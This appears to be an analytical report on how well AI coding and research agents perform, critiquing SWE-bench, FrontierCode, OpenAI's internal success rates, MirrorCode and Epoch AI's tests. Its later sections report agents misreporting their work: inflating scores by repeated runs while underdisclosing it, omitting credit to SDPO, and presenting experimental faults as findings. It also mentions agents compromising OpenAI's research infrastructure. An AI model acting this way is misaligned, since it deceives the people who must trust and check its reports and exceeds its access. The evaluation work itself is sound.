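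OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems. Its o3 model had failed each of these 138 at least some of the time in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention, such as repairs to two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

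This seems to conflict with METR's study, in which maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of them. The difference probably comes from the choice of problems. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, and overly strict tests would be more common among those. METR's sample was small and also wasn't random.

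The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without already knowing the answers, a model that didn't know them could score at most about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show further improvement.

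OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the option the hidden tests required.

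Strict tests make models look worse, while lenient tests and leaked answers make them look better. Correcting a score, or a horizon calculated from it, requires knowing the size of each effect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later found similar problems with it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of those tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. Some tests were too weak to catch incomplete work, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing AI.

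### FrontierCode and the maintainer's checklist

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had programmers build such a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, from June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours creating and checking each one. This figure doesn't measure how long a person would take to do the task.

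For each task, the maintainer wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it. The grader then combines several methods.

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Runs hidden tests |
| Whether it works despite different names or wording | A language model adapts the tests to the agent's code, then the grader runs them |
| Whether it breaks or clutters the project | Runs the project's own build, formatting and style checks |
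| Whether the agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Whether it changes only what it should | Checks which files and how many lines the agent changed |
| Whether the code is well written | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

Adapting the tests is meant to prevent failures like the one over "get_annotation". Running the agent's tests on the old code identifies tests that pass whether or not the problem is fixed.

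Some of the criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

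Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers per task. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For instance, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix it in both places.

These changes separated the models much more clearly. Eight models that had scored within 11 percentage points of each other on the previous version now spanned 28 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

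The model's 49.1% is an average score across all its changes, with blocked changes counted as zero, not the share that maintainers would merge. It equals the share of changes without a blocking fault multiplied by the average score of those changes. If those changes averaged 85%, about 58% of all changes would have passed. The share that passed can't be lower than 49.1%.

Maintainers don't read the individual submissions to FrontierCode. Its score predicts their decisions from criteria they wrote in advance, some of which a language model applies. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so the standard can vary a good deal between reviewers. FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, partly because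 Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the original changes had overlooked. Grading those original changes in the same way would show whether the standard is stricter, and by how much.

Cognition also has a stake in the results. It sells a coding agent and uses models from companies it ranks, including Anthropic, which published the 49.1% for its own model. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check the grading. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they say this figure counts wrong solutions that pass, and in another they say it also counts correct solutions that fail. Silas Alberti, who helped create FrontierCode, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that "we trust no eval". Before Cognition adopts a model, its best programmers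 use it for a day of real work and see whether they would keep the code.

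## Company researchers' own tasks: OpenAI's and Google's internal figures

The large AI companies can test their models on real work every day, because their own researchers give tasks to agents. These tasks weren't selected for being easy to grade, and many depend on code that exists only inside the company. In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on its agents' performance on such work. The reports' figures imply a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's newest suite.

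### An automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of creating an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

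The definition gives a human time but no success rate. A system that completed only one three-day task in ten would arguably meet it.

The figure that drew most attention was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, where a workday is eight hours. This counts the hours agents spent running, whatever they produced, so Fortune (2026) misread it when it described "more than three days of research output" for each day that OpenAI's researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also points out that the figure measures running time rather than output. It adds that researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but that OpenAI also had much more computing power by then.

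By October, the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of run time a day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once.

### How OpenAI judges a session

The September report also covers how often agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort records of sessions in which its researchers used coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long a person would need. The human times for most of METR's longest tasks are also estimates.

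OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome from the success rates, and its chart leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Excluding the uncertain sessions could change the success rate a great deal. If 30 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear, the reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The unclear sessions are also unlikely to be a random sample. It is easier to tell whether a repair worked than whether an analysis was sound, so the remaining tasks are probably tidier than the researchers' work as a whole.

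The classifier can make mistakes too. If it reversed one verdict in ten, agents would need a true success rate of 87.5% to get a measured rate of 80%. Random errors like these lower high measured success rates and raise low ones, so agents look less reliable on easy tasks than they are.

From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

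Counting only unaided successes is stricter, but it doesn't show exactly what the agents could have done alone. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong may step in after ten minutes, although the agent might have corrected the mistake itself an hour later. METR's tests don't have this problem because nobody is there to help.

### 46% of one group and 35% of the next

OpenAI's second report, from 18 November, has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). This time OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The table's figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

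| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so the November figures can't be added directly to the September chart. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, in which case the rise doesn't reflect ability alone.

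The two reports are compatible. If more than half of the successes in the longer group needed help, the total success rate was more than twice the unaided rate, which would put it above 26% for March. If the same proportion of successes had needed help in October, the total would have been above 70%. That is possible, but agents probably needed help less often by then.

An agent could also meet OpenAI's definition of a "research intern" while failing about two thirds of the longer tasks when left alone, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the agent to succeed most of the time. A manager who assumed that an "intern" could usually be left alone with a three-day task would expect too much.

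Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

With a gap that large, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose researchers give agents only these two kinds of work. If 30% of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is

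0.3 × 79% + 0.7 × 25% ≈ 41%

If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 63%, although the agents are no better at either kind.

There was some shift of this sort. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had proposed them because the official US catalogue of occupations describes an AI engineer's job too broadly to track its automation. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably monitoring and technical help, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

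The growth in monitoring probably explains some of the rise in success since March, if agents were already good at monitoring then. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because success rose by a similar amount in both length groups.

### Two hours and a work week

The two length groups are enough to estimate a rough horizon, because METR's formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, and each group provides one equation. The calculation below treats every task as if its length were the logarithmic midpoint of its group, which is 2.83 hours for the shorter group and 5.66 hours for the longer one.

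For October, the odds of success are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in the shorter group and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, in the longer one. Human time doubles between the two midpoints, so the slope is

β = ln(0.85/0.54)/ln 2 ≈ 0.66

The 50% horizon is then

h = 2.83 × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

The same calculation for March gives a slope of about 1 and a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes.

| Rough estimate from OpenAI's figures | March | October |
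|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Leading models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's TH2 suite, 18 times the October figure. A simpler reading of OpenAI's data treats 46% at about three hours as close enough to 50% and gives a factor of 13. Both ratios are rough because they compare different models, tasks and definitions.

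The largest of these differences may be that METR times newcomers to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who already know the company's systems. If contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 2 hours 13 minutes would take a contractor 11 to 40 hours.

A factor of 18, the top of that range, would close the whole gap. But the ratio comes from only four short tasks and was smallest for the one that took the maintainer longest, so 18 is probably too high for OpenAI's longer tasks.

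Scoring must also explain some of the gap, because agents' results drop so much under METR's holistic scoring. OpenAI uses a classifier, rather than a test program or a maintainer, to check what became of the work, which is probably closer to a user's standard. Models did worse on TH2's more costly tasks, so a horizon calculated only from those would also be shorter than a work week and closer to OpenAI's figures.

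As with computer use and security work, the growth rates differ much less than the levels. Going from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months implies a doubling time of about five months, but the published percentages are rounded, so anything from about four to six months fits them equally well. That is longer than the 3.6 months METR found on TH2, though much of the range lies within METR's confidence interval.

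### Naam's comparison at 80%

The 80% horizon in the table hardly changed, which is central to Ramez Naam's argument in his November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's results badly overstate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving. A futurist and novelist, he had already argued against expectations of runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

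For the comparison, Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier, and converts it into the 80% horizon that METR would be expected to find. He then divides that horizon by the 80% horizon he derives from the company's own data. When the two horizons are for matching models, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

He also makes the comparison with the most capable models available on 1 September, for which the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is fairly close to the 16 minutes calculated above from the company's two length groups.

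| What Naam compares with company data | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted horizon, matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Converted horizon, best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The last row refers to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence by the AI Futures Project.

Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. These wider conclusions are consistent with a short time horizon on Google's internal tasks.

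### How far to trust the conversion

In an addendum, Naam responds to several criticisms, starting with the objection that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. METR's older suites could not check the conversion for the newest models, which are beyond their range.

METR's newer suite allows a partial check. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours if the slope is 1, and about 4 hours if it is 0.6, the value for Claude Opus 4.6. To get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, the slope would have to be

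β = ln 4/ln(40/26.7) ≈ 3.4

That is far steeper than the curves METR has published. September's best models were also no newer than those METR reported on in November, so the figure of 26.7 hours is probably much too long, and the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably much too high.

The ratio of 33 is more reliable. Dividing 4 to 10 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a factor of 20 to 50, so the gap at 80% is probably real and at least as large as the one at 50%, even without the index. This doesn't mean METR's measurements are wrong, because METR warns that its horizons describe clean tasks and newcomers' time. The ratio is a much better argument against reading METR's chart as a forecast of what agents can do inside a company.

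Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the converted METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The rough estimates above also suggest slow growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But both estimates come from groups of tasks on which agents succeeded less than half the time, so the 80% point lies well outside the data. Rounding alone allows 9 to 17 minutes for March and 12 to 21 for October, so the horizon could have shrunk or more than doubled.

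If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks really has stalled, agents would be getting better at long jobs there without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That would be an important difference from METR's suite, where the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

Naam also considers the objection that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a fault whose records someone has deleted. Any agent would fail at such a task, however capable it was. METR tries to repair or remove broken tasks, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily requests.

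Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, and that on the rest the agent follows METR's curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. The formula then gives

t = h(1/0.94 − 1) ≈ h/16

Without the impossible tasks, the 80% horizon would be h/4. The impossible tasks cut it to a quarter of that, but shorten the 50% horizon by only about 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, whatever its ability.

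In this example, a ratio of 33 would drop to about eight. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, and a company's researchers probably notice many of them before asking an agent. Still, the possible drop is a good reason to put more weight on the 50% comparison.

Impossible tasks don't explain slow growth as easily, because their share of the tasks would have to rise. If it stays the same, the 80% horizon in the example is always a sixteenth of h, so it doubles whenever h does.

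That could have happened at OpenAI in two ways. Researchers may have begun to try more ambitious requests. Agents may also have lost access by the autumn that they needed for some tasks they could have completed in the spring. OpenAI tightened security after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, so teams had to change how they worked.

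### Handing over harder work

People give more difficult work to agents that they trust more. OpenAI's September report found that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same trend outside the company among users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. In May, OpenAI found that more than 70% of users had asked for something that would take a person over an hour.

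Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, because it compares three-hour tasks with other three-hour tasks. But some three-hour tasks are much harder for an agent than others, and researchers can change which ones they give it.

Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks every month, and its agent can do 30 of them in March and 60 in October. In March the team is cautious and delegates only 40 tasks, including 20 that the agent can do, so the success rate is 50%. In October the team delegates 90 tasks, including 55 that the agent can do, so the success rate is 61%. The number of tasks the agent can do has doubled, but its measured success rate has risen by only 11 percentage points.

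The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The success rate rises faster than the agent's ability if researchers learn what agents are good at, stop giving them tasks that keep failing, and write clearer instructions. The Rundown AI mentions better choices about what to delegate as one possible explanation for OpenAI's improvement.

Both effects are probably present, and the published figures can't separate them. OpenAI could separate them by saving a random sample of tasks from one month, along with the state of the code at the time, and giving them to later models. This would be expensive for tasks that need large experiments, but the results would be much closer to a test than to a record of use. A random sample of all the researchers' tasks, including the ones they did themselves, would be better still.

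### Whether Anthropic is different

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published any in the same detail. Some critics therefore suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case the figures from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do.

This can't explain the gap at OpenAI, whose model GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a horizon of about a work week on TH2. The difference between a work week and a few hours therefore appears within one company, although its researchers may have used other models for some of the work.

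The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The measure weights each task by the human time it takes, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks without help. Anthropic's definition also allows supervision, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

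METR had better access to Anthropic when it assessed the company's research in October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This is some evidence that agents are very useful to Anthropic's researchers, but it isn't an internal time horizon, and METR ran no controlled experiment. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible.

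### Useful when it fails half the time

Agents can still be useful to the companies when their internal horizons are short. By the simple model in the previous section, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks saves time on average if instructing it and checking the result take less than 83 minutes in total (0.46 × 180). Many tasks meet that condition easily, especially when the researcher does something else while the agent works.

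OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, which suggests they find them valuable. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. EconoTimes reports that this growth partly reflects more expensive models and changes in how agents run. The researchers presumably don't pay these prices themselves, so their usage is weaker evidence of value than a customer's would be.

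In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work.

A drop in requests for human help at OpenAI also suggests that agents are useful. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went. Much of this work probably consists of short, frequent problems where the researcher can see at once whether the fix worked. An agent with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes could handle a lot of it.

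The researchers OpenAI interviewed were less satisfied with the agents' ideas. They criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

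## Independent tests of long projects: rebuilding programs, office work and AI research

OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks behind its figures, and its own classifier judged the results. During 2026, outside groups also gave agents jobs that would take people weeks or months, and published both failures and successes. Their results range from a nearly perfect copy of a 16,000-line program to two research papers that experts rejected outright.

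### Rebuilding a program from the outside

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, requires an agent to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. All of them run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text.

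A MirrorCode task is in one way harder than the ports that companies have announced, because the agent has to design the whole program itself, whereas Sumner's agents could translate Bun file by file. The MirrorCode agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a table has an empty column, the agent can run the original on such a table and look at the output.

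The scoring program runs hundreds or thousands of tests and checks whether the copy's output is identical to the original's. Agents can run some of these tests while they work, but Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of them so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. Scoring also runs in a separate environment without the original program, so the copy can't call it. When the testers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

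A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test. This is a strict rule for a large program. If a copy gave the right output in 99.95% of cases and its errors were independent, its chance of passing 2,001 tests would be

0.9995²⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.37

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best AI-written copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, and the test they failed was for a rarely used command for editing dates. They didn't solve the task under the benchmark's rule, but Epoch AI reasonably considers them near-perfect.

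Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours) to rebuild gotree. The top of that range is more than three times the length of the longest tasks in METR's TH2. For the hardest programs, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates weeks to months. None of these times were measured, and the wide range for gotree shows how uncertain they are. Even if the job took a person only two weeks, the agent's cost would still be low, at about $3 for each hour of human work.

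### What the budget allows

Opus 4.7 scored highest when the full benchmark came out, at 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's creators, quoted in Import AI (2026), found that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

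Going from 30% to 56% roughly triples the odds of success. If success on these programs fell with human time about as steeply as on METR's tasks (a slope between 0.6 and 1), the 50% horizon would have grown three- to sixfold in a year, doubling about every five to eight months, compared with every 3.6 months on TH2. The comparison is very rough because it uses METR's slope and treats programs of very different sizes as if they all took a person the same time.

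Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per attempt, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the agent that rebuilt gotree after 4% of the spending it needed, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure. Epoch AI therefore allows far more. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. Like the run times that companies advertise, the length of this run isn't evidence that the agent succeeded.

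Changes to the budget and the set of programs also make scores from different versions of the benchmark hard to compare. The original tests allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and set no time limit. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which would cut short a 19-day run. It has also dropped the small programs and kept 15 medium and large ones. Agents rebuild each of these in two programming languages, with three attempts per language. A model could score higher on the leaderboard because it has more tokens, or lower because the easy programs are gone.

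### Whether models remember the originals

The benchmark uses open-source programs, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs that they had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed to rebuild others despite signs of memorisation. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason they succeeded, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

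One weakness of this evidence is that models probably remember famous programs best, and those programs may also be larger and harder to rebuild. A better test would compare remembered and unfamiliar programs of similar size. A model might also know how a program is organised without being able to recite its code, which would help with the part of the task that MirrorCode is meant to make difficult. One of the two languages on the leaderboard is usually Ada. Models have seen relatively little Ada code, so it is harder for them to reproduce remembered code directly, but knowing the program's design would still help.

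MirrorCode also doesn't measure code quality. An agent could solve a task with a program that no one else could understand, as long as the output was right. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, so a successful copy may be usable but still not be a program that a team would want to maintain.

### Doing Epoch AI's own work

Unlike rebuilding a program, most office work has no original to copy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capabilities index.

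Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index, eight points above Fable 5.1. A gain of eight points would triple METR's horizon, by the rough rule that five points correspond to one doubling. Even with that gain, Fable 5.2 didn't meet the employee standard.

An earlier round, in October, shows where models fall short. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, drafting short research articles, planning research projects and analysing data. The models had to find background information and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the criteria it would apply to a person's work.

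Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the best results, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these submissions or sent it back for changes, so this score doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work.

A model can meet most of a task's criteria on average and still rarely produce acceptable work. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To produce acceptable work half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. A model's average score could therefore rise a great deal before Epoch AI could hand over many tasks, and a small further rise could then greatly increase that number. In practice, the criteria aren't independent, and some are much harder than others.

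In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. This is worse than an untidy report because it would mislead a reader who trusted the conclusion. Catching such an error requires checking how the agent ran the experiment as well as reading its report.

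Other faults came from poor judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples to learn from when it made a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it put too much information into the chart, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They generally did better at programming and data analysis, where the task was clearer.

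Epoch AI has also removed a task because a model became good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate this step. Adding it back with full marks would raise an average of 65% over 11 tasks only to about 68%. But the removal makes it less surprising that no model did any of the remaining tasks well enough. Anyone comparing rounds would need to count the dropped tasks.

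The tests grew out of an attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, to automate his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the three tasks Ho chose, which would demand long-term planning, creativity and taste. The agents failed all three. Because Ho chose hard tasks, that result is a poor guide to the rest of the job, and the later, broader set is more informative. Still, all the tasks and the standard for judging them come from a single organisation with its own house style. Blind grading of employees' first drafts would show whether people consistently meet that standard. This seems worth checking because METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted.

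### Inventing a training method

AI research is a particularly important case because of the fear that AI systems could speed up their own development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to invent a new way of training a language model. The test compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

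Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or hours of computing on one specialised chip, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. The goal was to beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye measured progress as a share of the improvement that SDPO had achieved:

G = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

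A value of 1 would mean that the agent's method was as good as SDPO, and a value of 0 would mean it was no better than the existing method. On a generous reading, Sol reached 0.35. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from a trick. When Owen and Bye excluded the trick's contribution and compared the methods at similar training times, Sol's value fell to 0.15. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

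The trick was to repeat almost identical training runs and keep the best result. Training involves chance, so the same method gives slightly different scores each time. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of one point and a human gain of five points from SDPO, a useless method could appear to achieve about 30% of that gain.

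The agents' work records show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the scores, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open how deliberate this was. Either way, a person has to check all of the agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

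### When the answer was already known

By the time Owen and Bye finished the study, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. These models could no longer be used to test whether agents could come up with the idea themselves, but they could be used to test whether agents could carry out a good idea once they had it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched for that name in the code it was given. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change accounted for little of its score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of these attempts matched the original result.

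A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the failure. The agents also had trouble with the experiments, including telling whether a bad result meant the idea was wrong or they had implemented it badly.

This is a demanding comparison, however. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and many human attempts to improve on a strong method fail. A research team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also fall well short of it. InnovationEval shows that the agents didn't match a successful human project, but comparing them with typical researchers would require a group of researchers to attempt the same task. The test also covers only one invention, and another could be easier or harder for an agent to find.

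### Papers graded by the original researchers

Much research has no single score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

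They chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted. The AI Scientist-v2 system had three papers under review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The original researchers have spent months on the same question, so they are much better able to notice weak evidence or a poor choice of data.

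One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
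|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They then tested them on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's test, when it treated a fault in its experiment as a discovery.

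A shortage of time doesn't seem to explain the failures, although the agents had only six days and the researchers had taken months. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, or 7% of their time, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of the $3,000. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

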